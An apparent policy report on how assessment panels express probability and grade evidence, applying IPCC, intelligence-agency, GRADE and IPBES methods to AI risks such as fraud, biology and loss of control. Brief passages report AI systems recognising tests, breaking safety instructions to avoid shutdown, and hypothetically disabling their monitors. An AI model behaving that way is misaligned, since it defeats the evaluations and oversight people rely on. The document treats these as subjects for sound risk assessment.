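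"Unlikely" covers a different range on the IPCC, American and British scales, and only probabilities from about 25% to 33% fit all three. An IPCC author may use the word for a 2% risk, but a reader trained on the American directive would take it to mean at least 20%, or at least ten times the intended risk. A 40% chance is "unlikely" on the American scale, a "realistic possibility" on the British scale and "about as likely as not" on the IPCC scale.

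The terms for a 5% probability differ in tone as well as in meaning. An American analyst could justify either "almost no chance" or "very unlikely" for a 5% risk, while a British analyst would write "remote chance". An IPCC author could choose "unlikely" or "very unlikely", and in some cases the guidance also allows "extremely unlikely" (0–5%). Someone comparing a climate report with an intelligence report could easily conclude that the climate scientists were more worried.

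The British ranges have gaps between them. The designers made the boundaries approximate, but an exactly even chance has no term of its own, since "realistic possibility" ends below 50% and "likely" starts at about 55%. In the pilot study described earlier, the superforecasters' median estimate of 8% for a sudden acceleration in AI progress falls between "remote chance" and "highly unlikely", while the AI experts' 20% is at the top of "highly unlikely". Both figures are "unlikely" on the IPCC scale, so using only that word would hide the disagreement.

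Likelihood scales can differ even within one organisation. In the IPCC's 2007 assessment, the volume on physical science defined "likely" as a probability of more than 66%. *Communication of uncertainty in the Working Group II Fourth Assessment*, from the volume on impacts, defined it as 66 to 90%. A finding with a probability of 95% therefore met the first definition of "likely" but not the second, under which it was "very likely".

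The three bodies also have different rules for using their vocabularies. ODNI requires analysts to use one of its two sets of terms and to add a disclaimer if they mix them. British analysts may use other likelihood wording, but the UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* call for them to explain what it means. When there is enough information, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a full probability distribution, or a range such as 90–95%, to any of the words. They also bar authors from using "about as likely as not" to mean that nobody knows. Kent kept "possible" separate for a similar reason.

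### The 2009 experiment on IPCC sentences

Readers may not adopt a report's definitions of likelihood words. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested this with 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students. Each volunteer read 13 sentences based on the 2007 IPCC report, which used terms such as "very likely" and "unlikely". For each sentence, they estimated the probability the writers intended and the lowest and highest values the writers could have meant.

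The researchers split the volunteers into four groups. The first saw only the sentences. The second could also open the IPCC's table at any time. The third saw the IPCC's numerical range beside every term, and the fourth saw a narrower range.

When the text contained no numbers, readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. The median reading of "very likely" was 86%, although the IPCC means more than 90%, and a quarter of readers took it to mean less than 70%. The median reading was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely".

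The researchers counted a volunteer's range as consistent if both ends fell within the IPCC's limits. Access to the table raised the share of consistent ranges on the four main terms only a little, from 6% to 13.5%. Printing the numbers in the sentence helped more. It cut the share of best estimates outside the IPCC's limits from 53% to 41%, and moved the median reading of "unlikely" to 24% and of "very unlikely" to 17%.

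That last figure is odd, because the readers had a limit of 10% in front of them or, in one group, a narrower range within it. The test sentences may partly explain it. To get enough examples of the negative terms, the researchers reworded four sentences, and some became double negatives, such as a claim that it is "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". A volunteer who missed the second negative would have given a high probability. The results for "likely" and "very likely" don't have this problem, so they are a safer guide to how people read ordinary prose.

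The volunteers' general attitudes to climate change did not explain the spread in their answers. This makes it less likely that the spread came from sceptics refusing to accept the IPCC's figures, and suggests that similar confusion would arise on a less politically charged subject.

The group that saw narrower printed ranges did better on one measure, giving ranges that fell within the IPCC's limits 39% of the time, against 22% for the group that saw the full ranges. Budescu and colleagues therefore suggest that authors tighten the printed range when they know more, so that one finding might be "likely (66–85%)" and another "likely (80–90%)". Readers could then tell that the second finding was more probable and its estimate more precise.

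### The international study

In 2014 Budescu, Por, Broomell and Smithson published a much larger test, with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises it. Almost 11,000 people gave valid responses on eight IPCC sentences. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see the sentences with either the IPCC's table or the numerical range beside every term. The table here shows, in rounded figures, how often readings matched the IPCC's definitions.

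| Term | IPCC meaning | Matching readings, table only | Matching readings, range beside the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | Over 90% | 19% | 37% |

Across all the terms, the share of readings that matched the intended range rose from 27% to 40% when readers were shown that range, the news organisation FERN reported in *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*. The gain was largest for the most extreme terms, where the match rate roughly doubled. A panel would use those terms for a rare catastrophe or a near-certain harm, so the improvement comes where a misreading would do the most harm. But about 60% of readings still did not match the range, even when it was shown.

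In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the authors intended. They therefore underestimate the probability of dangers described as "very likely" and overestimate that of dangers described as "very unlikely". An official who reads a whole report this way will see less difference between the risks than its writers meant to convey.

Chinese readers depart much further from the IPCC's definitions than British readers do. In the study, printing the numbers brought readers' interpretations closer together across countries and languages, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. This is a strong reason for a UN panel to print them, since a phrase such as "realistic possibility" may have no close equivalent in another language, while a figure such as 10% needs no translation.

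### Changing the definitions instead

Another remedy is to redefine the terms to match how readers already understand them. Ho and colleagues asked people what probabilities they attached to the same four terms in everyday use, without context, and used the American answers to set a new range for each term. They then compared these ranges with British and Australian readers' interpretations of the IPCC sentences. According to Budescu, about 40% of interpretations matched the new ranges, against 26% for the IPCC's. He concludes that the IPCC's ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" are much too narrow and too extreme.

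Part of this gain is automatic, because a wider category captures more answers. A wider category is also less informative. If "very unlikely" extended well above 10%, a panel would need another term for the risks below that. Budescu's other proposals avoid much of this loss of information. He would keep the seven terms, remove the overlaps between them and always print a range, which authors could narrow when the data allow.

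Some IPCC authors doubted there was a problem. Verma, Howgego and Padma quote N. H. Ravindranath, who helped to draft the summary for policymakers on climate change mitigation. He said policymakers from 195 countries had understood the descriptions and raised no serious objections, and that a change was unlikely. His colleague Shreekant Gupta thought the IPCC would do well to consider the study carefully. The study does leave room for Ravindranath's view, because it tested members of the public rather than officials who read such reports for a living. But the lack of objections is weak evidence that policymakers understood the descriptions. Kent's board members were professionals who had written the sentence containing "serious possibility", and none of them had objected to the phrase even though they understood it differently.

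When Janzwood examined later IPCC special reports in *Confident, likely, or both?*, the IPCC had not updated its uncertainty framework since 2010, despite criticism that authors had applied it inconsistently.

### How severity changes a word

Readers may interpret the same word differently when the outcome is worse. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn authors about this, and it matters for AI reports because they cover risks ranging from fraud to the loss of human control over AI. If readers interpret "unlikely" differently depending on the stakes, they can't use it to compare these risks, even if the panel applied it consistently.

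The severity of an event could shift a reader's interpretation of a probability word in either direction. An official may reason that experts would mention a global catastrophe only if the chance were substantial, and so read "unlikely" as 30%, but read the same word as 15% for a power cut. Or the official may suspect that the experts chose a strong word to get attention, and assume a lower probability. Budescu and colleagues describe earlier research by Patt and Schrag, who found that writers and readers interpret probability words differently and that their interpretations depend on the severity of the event. Patt and Schrag suspected that the public might therefore underestimate the probabilities in IPCC reports.

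The 2009 experiment offers only limited support for a large effect of severity. It found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term, except for "likely", to which volunteers assigned a higher probability in a sentence about extremely hot and cold nights than in one about a sea level rise of no more than four metres. The paper attributes this mainly to the vagueness of "most extreme" nights, but allows that severity might have contributed. However, none of the sentences differed in severity as much as financial fraud and human extinction do.

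Readers can disagree about the event as well as the word. Two people may both take "very unlikely" to mean 5% and still disagree about whether a change in ocean currents counts as "large" and "abrupt". Loss of control has the same problem, because the Safety Report's definition changed between 2024 and 2026. Budescu and colleagues advise authors to define events as precisely as they can and to attach probabilities mainly to unambiguous events.

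### Whether a word points to the event or away from it

Two phrases can express the same probability but leave different impressions. "It is unlikely that the attack will succeed" directs attention to the attack failing, while "there is a small chance that the attack will succeed" directs it to the attack succeeding. Kent noticed this in the 1960s, writing that if an important event has a 30% chance, calling it "improbable" will probably sound much more negative than the writer intends. He suggested using a few more words to describe such an event.

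He also pointed out that negative phrasing hides the chance that the event will happen. If a report says Castro is "unlikely" to try to shoot down an American U-2 spy plane, readers should understand that there is about a 25% chance he will try. Even "almost certain" that he will not try leaves a chance of up to about 5%, which is what matters to the pilot.

On the British yardstick, "realistic possibility" and "remote chance" draw attention to an event happening, while the two terms between them, "unlikely" and "highly unlikely", draw attention to it not happening. A reader could therefore find a "remote chance" of a disaster (5% or less) more alarming than a "highly unlikely" disaster (10–20%).

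Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend stating both the chance that something will happen and the chance that it won't, because people react more negatively to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving. A panel could write that a model has about a 10% chance of giving dangerous help in a certain test and about a 90% chance of not doing so. This makes the sentence longer, but readers get both figures instead of only the one the panel chose to mention.

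### Overlapping ranges

On the IPCC scale, "likely" means anything from 66% to 100%, so it includes near-certainty. In conversation, people assume that a speaker who was nearly certain would have used a stronger word, as when a doctor tells a patient that a treatment will "likely" work. A reader who makes the same assumption about the IPCC will take "likely" to mean something like 66–90%, and will underestimate the probability of any finding that the IPCC considered more certain than that.

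The ranges overlap because the evidence sometimes establishes only a lower limit. If several models give probabilities above 66% but differ on how far above, authors can truthfully write "likely" without claiming that the probability is below 90%. A scale whose ranges didn't overlap would force them to state an upper limit as well.

On this scale, "unlikely" means 0–33%, so a panel could use it for a one-in-a-million event or for one with a 30% chance. If some members put a risk at 1% and others at 25%, all of them can agree to call it unlikely. Budescu and colleagues count this as a reason for using words, because vague terms can bridge disagreements among authors. But they suspect that readers' interpretations often vary more than the authors' own views do. If they are right, a panel that uses "unlikely" to accommodate a modest disagreement may leave its readers disagreeing more than its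 members did.

### What rounding to a few words costs

Even a reader who knows the scale perfectly loses some information when a panel replaces a number with a word. One common way to score a forecast is to take the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is p and the reader uses q, the average score is

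p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Even a reader who knew the true probability would incur the first term on the right. The second term is the penalty added by rounding. Suppose an analyst correctly judges a risk to be 6% and writes "very unlikely" under the American directive, and the reader takes the midpoint of the range, 12.5%. The first term is 0.0564 and the second is about 0.0042, so rounding makes the score between 7% and 8% worse.

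A reader can misunderstand a likelihood word and believe that the risk is twice as large as the analyst thinks. If a precaution is worth taking only when the risk is above 10%, the reader could then take it even though the analyst's estimate doesn't justify it.

The gap is larger for very rare events. The British term "remote chance" covers both a 5% risk and a 0.01% risk, which differ by a factor of 500. If the event would kill 100,000 people, the expected deaths are 5,000 in one case and 10 in the other. A reader who assumed 2.5% for the rarer event would add only about 0.0006 to the average score. Such scores barely reflect the errors that matter most for catastrophes, which is one reason some people want panels to publish numbers for these risks.

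Intelligence agencies have nevertheless preferred words. In January 1976 the US Defense Intelligence Agency tried putting percentages in two of its main product lines, according to a history published by the CIA, but the current American directive still requires analysts to use verbal terms for likelihood. The UK government explains that a figure such as 55% could make a judgement look more precise than it is, because most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data. That is a good argument against giving 55% alone, but a weaker one against "likely (55–75%)", which shows the imprecision and is the format that helped readers in both experiments.

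### "Could plausibly"

Reports on AI often use phrases that are on none of these scales. An invented example is "AI agents could plausibly disable the systems that monitor them." By Kent's rules, "could" means only that the event is neither certain nor impossible. "Plausibly" makes it sound more likely without indicating how much more, and Kent found the same fault in "serious possibility". The British guidance similarly criticises "might", because such terms imply a judgement without making clear what it is.

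Kent identified a further ambiguity in "could", which can also describe a capability, as in a claim that the Soviets could develop a certain radar. The sentence about AI agents may therefore mean that they have the skills to disable monitoring, or that there is some chance that they will do it. Evidence for the first, such as a laboratory test, doesn't establish much about the second. The writers might have meant any of the following, and the figures are again invented:

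- "In laboratory tests, AI agents were able to disable the systems that monitor them. The panel has no evidence that they have done so in use."
- "It is possible that AI agents will disable the systems that monitor them in a major company by 2030. The panel cannot estimate how likely this is."
- "It is unlikely (10–20%) that AI agents will disable the systems that monitor them in a major company by 2030, which leaves an 80–90% chance that they will not."
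- "Panel members' estimates of the chance that this will happen by 2030 run from 1% to 30%."

An official would respond differently to each of these. The first is a reason for better monitoring of the agents already in use, and the second is a reason for research into how the probability could be estimated. The official can use the third to weigh the cost of a precaution against the probability, and the fourth to check whether the decision changes between 1% and 30%. The last three versions also include a date. Without one, the figures would mean little, since a 15% chance by 2030 is a very different risk from a 15% chance by 2060.

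## Grading the evidence behind a claim

An evidence grade shows readers whether a phrase such as "unlikely (10–20%)" is based on hundreds of observations or on a short discussion among six experts. Climate science, medicine and biodiversity research each have a grading system that an AI panel could borrow, although evidence about AI has some weaknesses that the designers of those systems did not face.

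### The IPCC's grid

Under the 2010 guidance by Mastrandrea and colleagues, climate authors begin by making two judgements about a finding. They rate the evidence as "limited", "medium" or "robust" based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. The evidence may be theory, observations, model results or expert judgement, and it is most robust when several independent, high-quality lines of research support the same conclusion. They then rate the degree of agreement as "low", "medium" or "high". Janzwood describes this as agreement in the scientific literature, so it is not a vote among the authors.

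The judgements of evidence and agreement place the finding in one of nine cells, and the authors then choose one of five levels of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". More evidence and more agreement generally mean more confidence, but the guidance doesn't fix a level for each cell, so two teams could put the same finding in the same cell and choose different levels.

If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors report that without assigning a confidence level. If only one of the two is strong, they assign a level when they can, and otherwise describe the evidence and agreement, as in "robust evidence, medium agreement". In every case they should include a "traceable account", a passage in the chapter explaining how they weighed the evidence.

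What the authors may report also depends on how much they know about the quantity in question:

| What the authors know | What they report |
|---|---|
| The processes are poorly understood or nobody can measure them | Evidence and agreement only |
| The direction of a change but not its size | A confidence level, if possible |
| The order of magnitude | A confidence level, if possible, with a check on the main assumptions |
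| A range | A likelihood for the range, if possible, and otherwise a confidence level |
| A probability | A likelihood, provided that confidence is high or very high |
| A full probability distribution | The distribution, including its extremes, on the same condition |

The condition in the last two rows allows authors to leave out the confidence level when they give a likelihood, so "likely" on its own implies at least high confidence. A reader who doesn't know this rule could easily think "likely (high confidence)" is the stronger statement, but the two mean the same.

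The IPCC kept this framework for its Sixth Assessment, which it completed in 2023.

### GRADE in medicine

Medical panels mostly use GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation, which an international group of health researchers began developing in 2000. They grade the evidence for each outcome separately, because there can be good evidence that a drug lowers blood pressure but poor evidence that it prevents strokes.

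The starting grade depends on the kind of study. Evidence from randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, starts at "high". Evidence from observational studies, in which researchers compare people who happened to get the treatment with people who didn't, starts at "low". The panel can then lower the grade by one or two levels for each of five reasons:

- **Risk of bias:** the researchers ran the studies in a way that could distort the result, for example by losing track of many participants.
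- **Inconsistency:** the studies give different results and nobody can explain why.
- **Indirectness:** the patients, treatments or outcomes differ from the ones the panel is asking about.
- **Imprecision:** the studies had too few participants, or too few events, to rule out a very different effect.
- **Publication bias:** studies with unwelcome results have probably stayed unpublished.

A panel can also raise the grade, usually for observational studies, if the effect is very large, if a bigger dose produces a bigger effect, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect instead of creating it. No trial has assigned people to smoke for decades, for example, but heavy smokers have many times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, and the risk rises with the amount they smoke.

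The final grade is "high", "moderate", "low" or "very low". "High" means the panel is very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate, and "very low" means the true effect is probably quite different from it.

GRADE is more informative than a bare confidence level because the panel records why it lowered the grade. A government can address imprecision by paying for a larger trial of the same kind, but addressing indirectness requires a trial with different participants or a different outcome. GRADE suits questions about whether an intervention changes an outcome, so it could be used to assess whether access to an AI model helps novices with laboratory work. It is much less useful for assessing whether humans will lose control of AI systems that nobody has built.

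### The four boxes of IPBES

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which assesses the state of nature for governments, uses a smaller grid with a name for each box:

| | Low agreement | High agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **Much good evidence** | Unresolved | Well established |
| **Little evidence** | Inconclusive | Established but incomplete |

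"Unresolved" means that several independent studies exist and their conclusions conflict. "Established but incomplete" means that the few existing studies broadly agree. A government should respond differently to the two. More studies of the same kind could settle an incomplete finding but might only add to an unresolved dispute, so in an unresolved case it makes more sense to fund research into why the results differ.

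The wording of a claim can change its grade. "AI reduces employment" looks unresolved, because the American and Danish figures on AI and jobs conflict. "AI has reduced the employment of young American workers in exposed occupations" could be graded established but incomplete, and the Danish figures would hardly be relevant to it.

### How consistently authors apply the grades

The IPCC's system has had the most scrutiny. In 2017 Mach and colleagues counted the uncertainty terms in two full IPCC assessments, and Janzwood extended the count to three special reports from 2018 and 2019. The summaries for policymakers averaged 4.3 such terms a page in the 2007 assessment and about 11 in the two 2019 reports.

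Confidence levels made up 79%, 94% and 98.5% of the terms in the three newer summaries. Statements of evidence and agreement had almost disappeared, with none in the 2018 summary and only 1.5% and 0.5% of the terms in the other two. They were still common in the chapters, but a minister who reads only the summary can't find out what lay behind a grade.

Low-certainty findings in the chapters also dropped out of the summaries. Janzwood interviewed 14 people who had worked on the two 2019 reports or supported their authors, and all of them thought summaries should concentrate on the most robust science. One expected governments to ask why the panel was telling them about things in which it had low confidence. Concentrating on robust findings is reasonable in climate science, which has many of them. An AI panel that did the same would say a lot about current fraud and almost nothing about the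 risks that led governments to ask for an assessment. The 2010 guidance has a better rule, which is to present low-confidence findings only in areas of major concern and explain why they are included.

Authors' habits also vary by field. In the 2018 report, 71% of the likelihood terms came from a single chapter, which also had 42% of the report's authors who had experience in the IPCC's physical science group. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) surveyed IPCC authors in 2018 and found that 81% of physical scientists followed the confidence guidance always or very frequently, against 53% of social scientists and 50% of engineers. The comparison is rough because people could skip questions, and 47% of the 346 who opened the survey didn't give their discipline. If anything, the survey probably overstates how often authors follow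 the guidance, since those who ignore it had less reason to answer. An AI panel with computer scientists, economists and human rights specialists has to reconcile habits that differ at least as much.

Kause and colleagues also asked authors which confidence level they would assign to seven of the nine cells. Confidence rose more with stronger evidence than with higher agreement. Only 3% declined to assign a level when the evidence was robust and agreement was high, but 14% declined when the evidence was robust and agreement was low. Most authors were therefore willing to summarize conflicting good studies with a single confidence level.

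As a result, "low confidence" can describe a question that hardly anyone has studied or one that many people have studied with conflicting results. A reader of the summary can't tell which, although the IPBES boxes would separate the two cases without adding length. Mach and colleagues proposed a larger change, replacing the confidence scale with five levels of scientific understanding.

Authors also disagree about what a confidence level adds. Most of Janzwood's interviewees treated the grid as a conversion table, in which limited evidence with high agreement becomes "medium confidence". Two thought that authors who assign a confidence level also commit themselves to the finding, whereas "robust evidence, high agreement" only describes the literature. Janzwood recommends that each chapter team set its conversion rules at the start and publish them.

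### Confidence mistaken for likelihood

The two scales themselves cause a more serious confusion. Suppose 95 of 100 runs of a climate model show less sea ice in 2050. One of Janzwood's interviewees thought that "very likely" and "very confident" express about the same degree of trust that the ice will shrink. Most of the others used "very likely" to describe the model's results and confidence to judge the model's quality. If the model is poor, an author with the second view could write "very likely (low confidence)", which an author with the first view would find contradictory. The guidance discourages the combination, but some authors still add confidence levels to likelihoods.

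Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, argues that the IPCC's likelihoods don't have a single statistical meaning, because some come from methods that treat probability as a long-run frequency and others from methods that treat it as a degree of belief. He concludes that the likelihood terms express only how compatible the evidence is with a hypothesis according to some scoring method. If he is right, an official who multiplies an IPCC likelihood by the cost of a flood is reading more into the likelihood than the calculation behind it supports.

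The IPCC's estimates of climate sensitivity, how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled, show why two scales are useful. The IPCC gave the same range, 1.5 to 4.5°C, in 1990, 1995, 2001 and 2013. Only a confidence grade could have shown how much the research behind that range grew in those years.

The 2013 assessment also shows how the scales can conflict. It called warming of 1.5 to 4.5°C "likely" with high confidence, and warming above 6°C "very unlikely" with medium confidence. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, which leaves at most 34% for everything outside that range. The assessment therefore implied high confidence that the probability of warming above 6°C was at most 34%, but only medium confidence that it was below 10%.

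These statements are consistent if the grade applies to the probability range and not to the event. A wide range is easier to defend, so it warrants more confidence than a narrow one. Janzwood discusses a proposal to define the scales this way. An AI panel could write, for example, that it has high confidence that the chance of some outcome is below 50% but only low confidence that it is below 10%. That wording would let members who disagree about the narrow range endorse the wide one without hiding the dispute.

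### Weaknesses of evidence about AI

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, supply much of the evidence about what AI can do. If the questions were in a model's training data, a high score may reflect memory. Suppose a model has seen 40 of 100 questions and answers all of those and half of the other 60 correctly. It scores 70%, although it would answer only 50% of new questions correctly. A panel can't correct for this without knowing how many questions the model had seen, and outsiders usually don't have access to the training data.

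Behavioural tests have a different problem, because models increasingly recognise them. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, this leads to misleading results that favour the systems' continued operation. More testing reduces random error, but it doesn't remove a bias that all the tests share. If a model can recognise tests, passing twenty safety tests may provide little more evidence than passing one, and authors who count them as twenty consistent studies would wrongly call the evidence robust. The bias mostly makes models look safer than they are, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real use, whereas a model that breaks its instructions in a test has at least shown that it can.

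Because developers decide which of their results to publish, a panel has to consider publication bias even when it can't detect any. The Panel calls the institutions needed for independent assessment "embryonic" and notes that leading developers have begun to restrict the release of models that exceed their own risk thresholds. That may be a sensible precaution, but it gives independent researchers the least access to the models a panel most needs to know about.

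Much of the published work consists of preprints, which have not yet been peer reviewed. Excluding them would leave a panel with studies of older models. If a panel includes them, it should check whether they are independent, because ten preprints that run the same benchmark on the same three models are closer to one line of evidence than to ten.

Findings about current AI systems go out of date quickly. According to a study that the Panel cites, the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, if a study takes a year to reach a panel, the newest systems can complete tasks about three to eight times as long as the systems it tested could. Climate assessments don't have this problem, because sea ice measurements from 1990 still help to establish a trend in the same physical system.

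If researchers show that a model can do something dangerous, later models can usually do it too, unless developers have added safeguards, but a finding that a model can't do something may be out of date within months. Test dates therefore matter most for findings of the second kind. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that authors can become anchored on earlier versions of an assessment, and an AI panel that edits last year's text could easily carry forward a grade for models that few people still use. The Panel plans to update its report during the year and to publish briefs on particular subjects, which should help.

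### Reporting standards for AI evaluations

Grading evidence requires knowing what the researchers did, which developers' reports often leave out. STREAM, a standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, sets out what a developer's model report should disclose about chemical and biological evaluations, including how the test relates to a real threat, how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, and how people performed on the same tasks. TRIPOD-LLM, also from 2025, is a checklist for studies that use large language models in health care.

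Both grade how completely a study is reported, not how strongly it supports a conclusion. A developer could meet every item in STREAM and still report a test that the model had recognised. But the report would give a panel the details it needs to lower the grade for indirectness or imprecision. At present, a panel may have only a score and a sentence of interpretation.

### Fraud, biology and loss of control on the grid

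The three risks have very different evidence behind them. The table applies the IPCC's method to two claims about each. The grades are illustrative, and a panel with more time might move some by a cell.

| Claim | Evidence | Agreement | What a panel could report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals use AI-generated content to commit fraud | Robust | High | Very high confidence, or a plain statement of fact |
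| AI has greatly increased total losses from fraud | Limited | Medium | Low confidence |
| Mid-2025 models made novices many times more likely to complete a sequence of laboratory tasks | Medium, and mostly against | Medium | Medium confidence that they did not |
| Current models give novices substantial help in making a biological weapon | Limited | Low | Evidence and agreement only |
| AI systems sometimes break safety instructions in laboratory tests | Medium | High | High confidence |
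| Humans will lose control of advanced AI systems | Limited | Low | Evidence and agreement only |

The two fraud claims get different grades because documented cases show that AI-enabled fraud happens but not how often. A single grade for both would be wrong for one of them. A finance ministry can rely on the first row when deciding whether to warn the public, but the second row is little help in setting a budget based on the size of the losses.

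In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial testing whether AI models from mid-2025 helped novices complete a core sequence of biology laboratory tasks. Among the 153 participants, 5.2% of those with AI finished the sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

Under GRADE, this evidence would start at "high" because the trial assigned the AI at random. But if the groups were about equal in size, only about nine people finished, and a standard 95% interval for the AI group's completion rate runs from roughly a fifth of the control group's rate to nearly three times it. The trial is therefore good evidence against a tenfold advantage but weak evidence against a doubling. A panel would have to lower the grade for imprecision.

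The grade would fall again for indirectness if the question were about current models, because developers have since released more capable ones. The laboratory tasks are also only a stand-in for making a weapon, which involves further steps. The grade would then be "low" or "very low", even though the trial is the right kind of study.

The Safety Report's evidence on expert-level laboratory instructions suggests that models could help novices. This is compatible with the trial's result, since a model may give correct instructions that a novice still fails to carry out, but it leaves the claim about current models with limited evidence and low agreement. "No evidence of help to novices" would be a poor summary, because a reader could think that a large study of current models had found none. A better summary would be "one trial of mid-2025 models found no clear benefit, but it was too small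 to exclude a doubling, and the result may not hold for newer models".

The loss-of-control claim belongs in the first row of the IPCC's earlier table, which covers poorly understood processes. Under the guidance, authors should not assign a confidence level to such claims but should explain what the outcome depends on. They should also consider grading a cause separately from its effect, especially when the effect would be severe and fairly certain once the cause occurred.

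A panel could therefore grade several links in the scenario separately. The first is that systems will break safety instructions to avoid being shut down. There are laboratory cases of this, which other researchers can try to reproduce. The second is that systems will become capable enough to evade determined human efforts to stop them, which is a forecast with much weaker support. The third is that regaining control of a system that did both would be difficult. Most experts would probably agree with this, although the evidence would be mainly theoretical. An official could see from the separate grades that research on the second link would be the most useful, but could not see this from a single grade of "limited evidence, low agreement" for the whole scenario.

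## Disagreements about facts, concepts and values

Readers who see "low agreement" beside a finding learn that experts disagree, but not about what. Suppose a panel writes that experts disagree about whether AI threatens jobs. Two economists may expect different numbers of people to be out of work in 2030. Or they may expect the same number, but one of them also counts people who move into worse-paid work. Or they may agree on both and differ over whether cheaper services make up for the losses. A labour ministry can help with a dispute over numbers by paying for better statistics, and if the economists are counting different people, it can ask for both counts. It is up to the minister to decide whether cheaper services make up for lost jobs.

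These are examples of three kinds of disagreement:

- A factual disagreement is about what is or will be the case, including what causes what. More data would settle it.
- A conceptual disagreement is about what a term means. An agreed definition would settle it.
- A value disagreement is about what matters, or how much risk is acceptable. It would remain even if the parties had all the data and used every word in the same way.

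Most public disputes mix disagreements about facts, concepts and values, so the test works best on one claim at a time. The test also doesn't show when a disagreement can be settled, and the data that would settle a factual one may arrive long after a government has to act.

### Young workers' jobs in America and Denmark

The American and Danish findings on AI and employment look like a factual disagreement. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) compared age groups using records from ADP, a large American payroll company. It found the relative fall in young workers' employment in occupations exposed to AI that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports. In an August 2026 update, the Stanford researchers put the gap between these workers and their peers at 19% but found no widespread displacement.

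Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records. They compared workers who had taken up AI chatbots with those who hadn't, and found close to zero effect on earnings and hours.

Both results may be correct, because the researchers made different comparisons. If employers across an occupation hired fewer juniors, chatbot users and non-users would face the same weak job market, so comparing them would show little difference. The American comparison between age groups would pick up the change, but it could also pick up other reasons young people were struggling to find work.

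The UN Panel attributes the difference to institutions. Protection against dismissal, the most obvious such institution, is a weak explanation because Danish employers can dismiss staff fairly easily by European standards. Researchers could test the Panel's reading by applying the American method to Danish 22- to 25-year-olds. If young Danes in exposed occupations had also lost ground, the difference in method would explain much of the gap. If they hadn't, the institutional explanation would gain support, although researchers would need to study more countries to identify which institution mattered. Company announcements would be weaker evidence than such a study, since the Panel warns that some firms misleadingly attribute layoffs to AI.

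Experts have a similar factual dispute about AI's economic effects. The Panel cites a large survey in which the vast majority of the disagreement remained when experts assumed the same AI progress. Data on how firms and workers adapt would therefore do more to settle the dispute than better measurements of what AI models can do, which would settle little of it.

### Loss of control and artificial general intelligence

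The Safety Report's 2024 and 2026 definitions of loss of control differ over harm and recovery, and other writers define related terms in still other ways. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the "doom" in estimates of AI doom generally includes extinction, permanent human disempowerment and the collapse of civilisation. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, define an existential catastrophe as extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. They count a collapse only if annual world output stays below $1 trillion, or the population below 1 million, for at least a million years.

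Suppose that from 2080 AI systems make every important decision, and billions of people live comfortably but can never take back control. The broader usage of "doom" includes this future, but Rosenberg and colleagues' definition of "existential catastrophe" does not. An expert who gave this future a 15% chance and extinction a 1% chance could truthfully report a 16% chance of doom or a 1% chance of existential catastrophe. If a panel placed those answers side by side, they would look like a disagreement even though they reflect the same beliefs.

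Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) also differ. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, defines it as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Rosenberg and colleagues avoid the term and ask about "powerful AI", which exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. A system that designed better experiments than any scientist but made too many mistakes to do office work would meet Field's definition but not the other two.

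Field notes that answers in earlier surveys changed with the definition of AGI. When two experts give different dates, a panel should show both the same description of a system and ask when they expect it to exist. If the gap closes, the disagreement was conceptual. Any gap that remains is a factual disagreement worth reporting.

People may find it hard to agree on a definition when they care about what follows from using the word. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) compares the views of Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the AI companion company Replika, and the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman. Huberman doesn't dispute Kuyda's evidence that AI companions reduce loneliness, but he disputes whether a result achieved with an artificial partner counts as the good that people want from company. They would still disagree if they settled whether to call it "connection", because the dispute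 is largely about values.

### Present harms and possible later ones

Some advocates of responsible AI development think talk of extinction distracts from nearer problems such as misinformation and job losses. This disagreement is partly about values, which is easiest to see by assuming that everyone agrees on the facts.

A ministry might have money for only one of two programmes. The first would spare 100,000 people a serious loss from AI-enabled fraud this year. The second would remove a 1% chance of a disaster that inflicts the same loss on each of 10 million people in ten years' time. The expected number of people spared is 100,000 in both cases. One adviser prefers the fraud programme because she discounts later losses by 5% a year, which reduces the value of the second programme to about 61,000 present losses. Another prefers to prevent the disaster because he applies no discount and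 thinks that a country copes better with scattered losses than with 10 million at once. They accept the same figures and use no ambiguous terms, so more data or clearer definitions would not resolve their disagreement.

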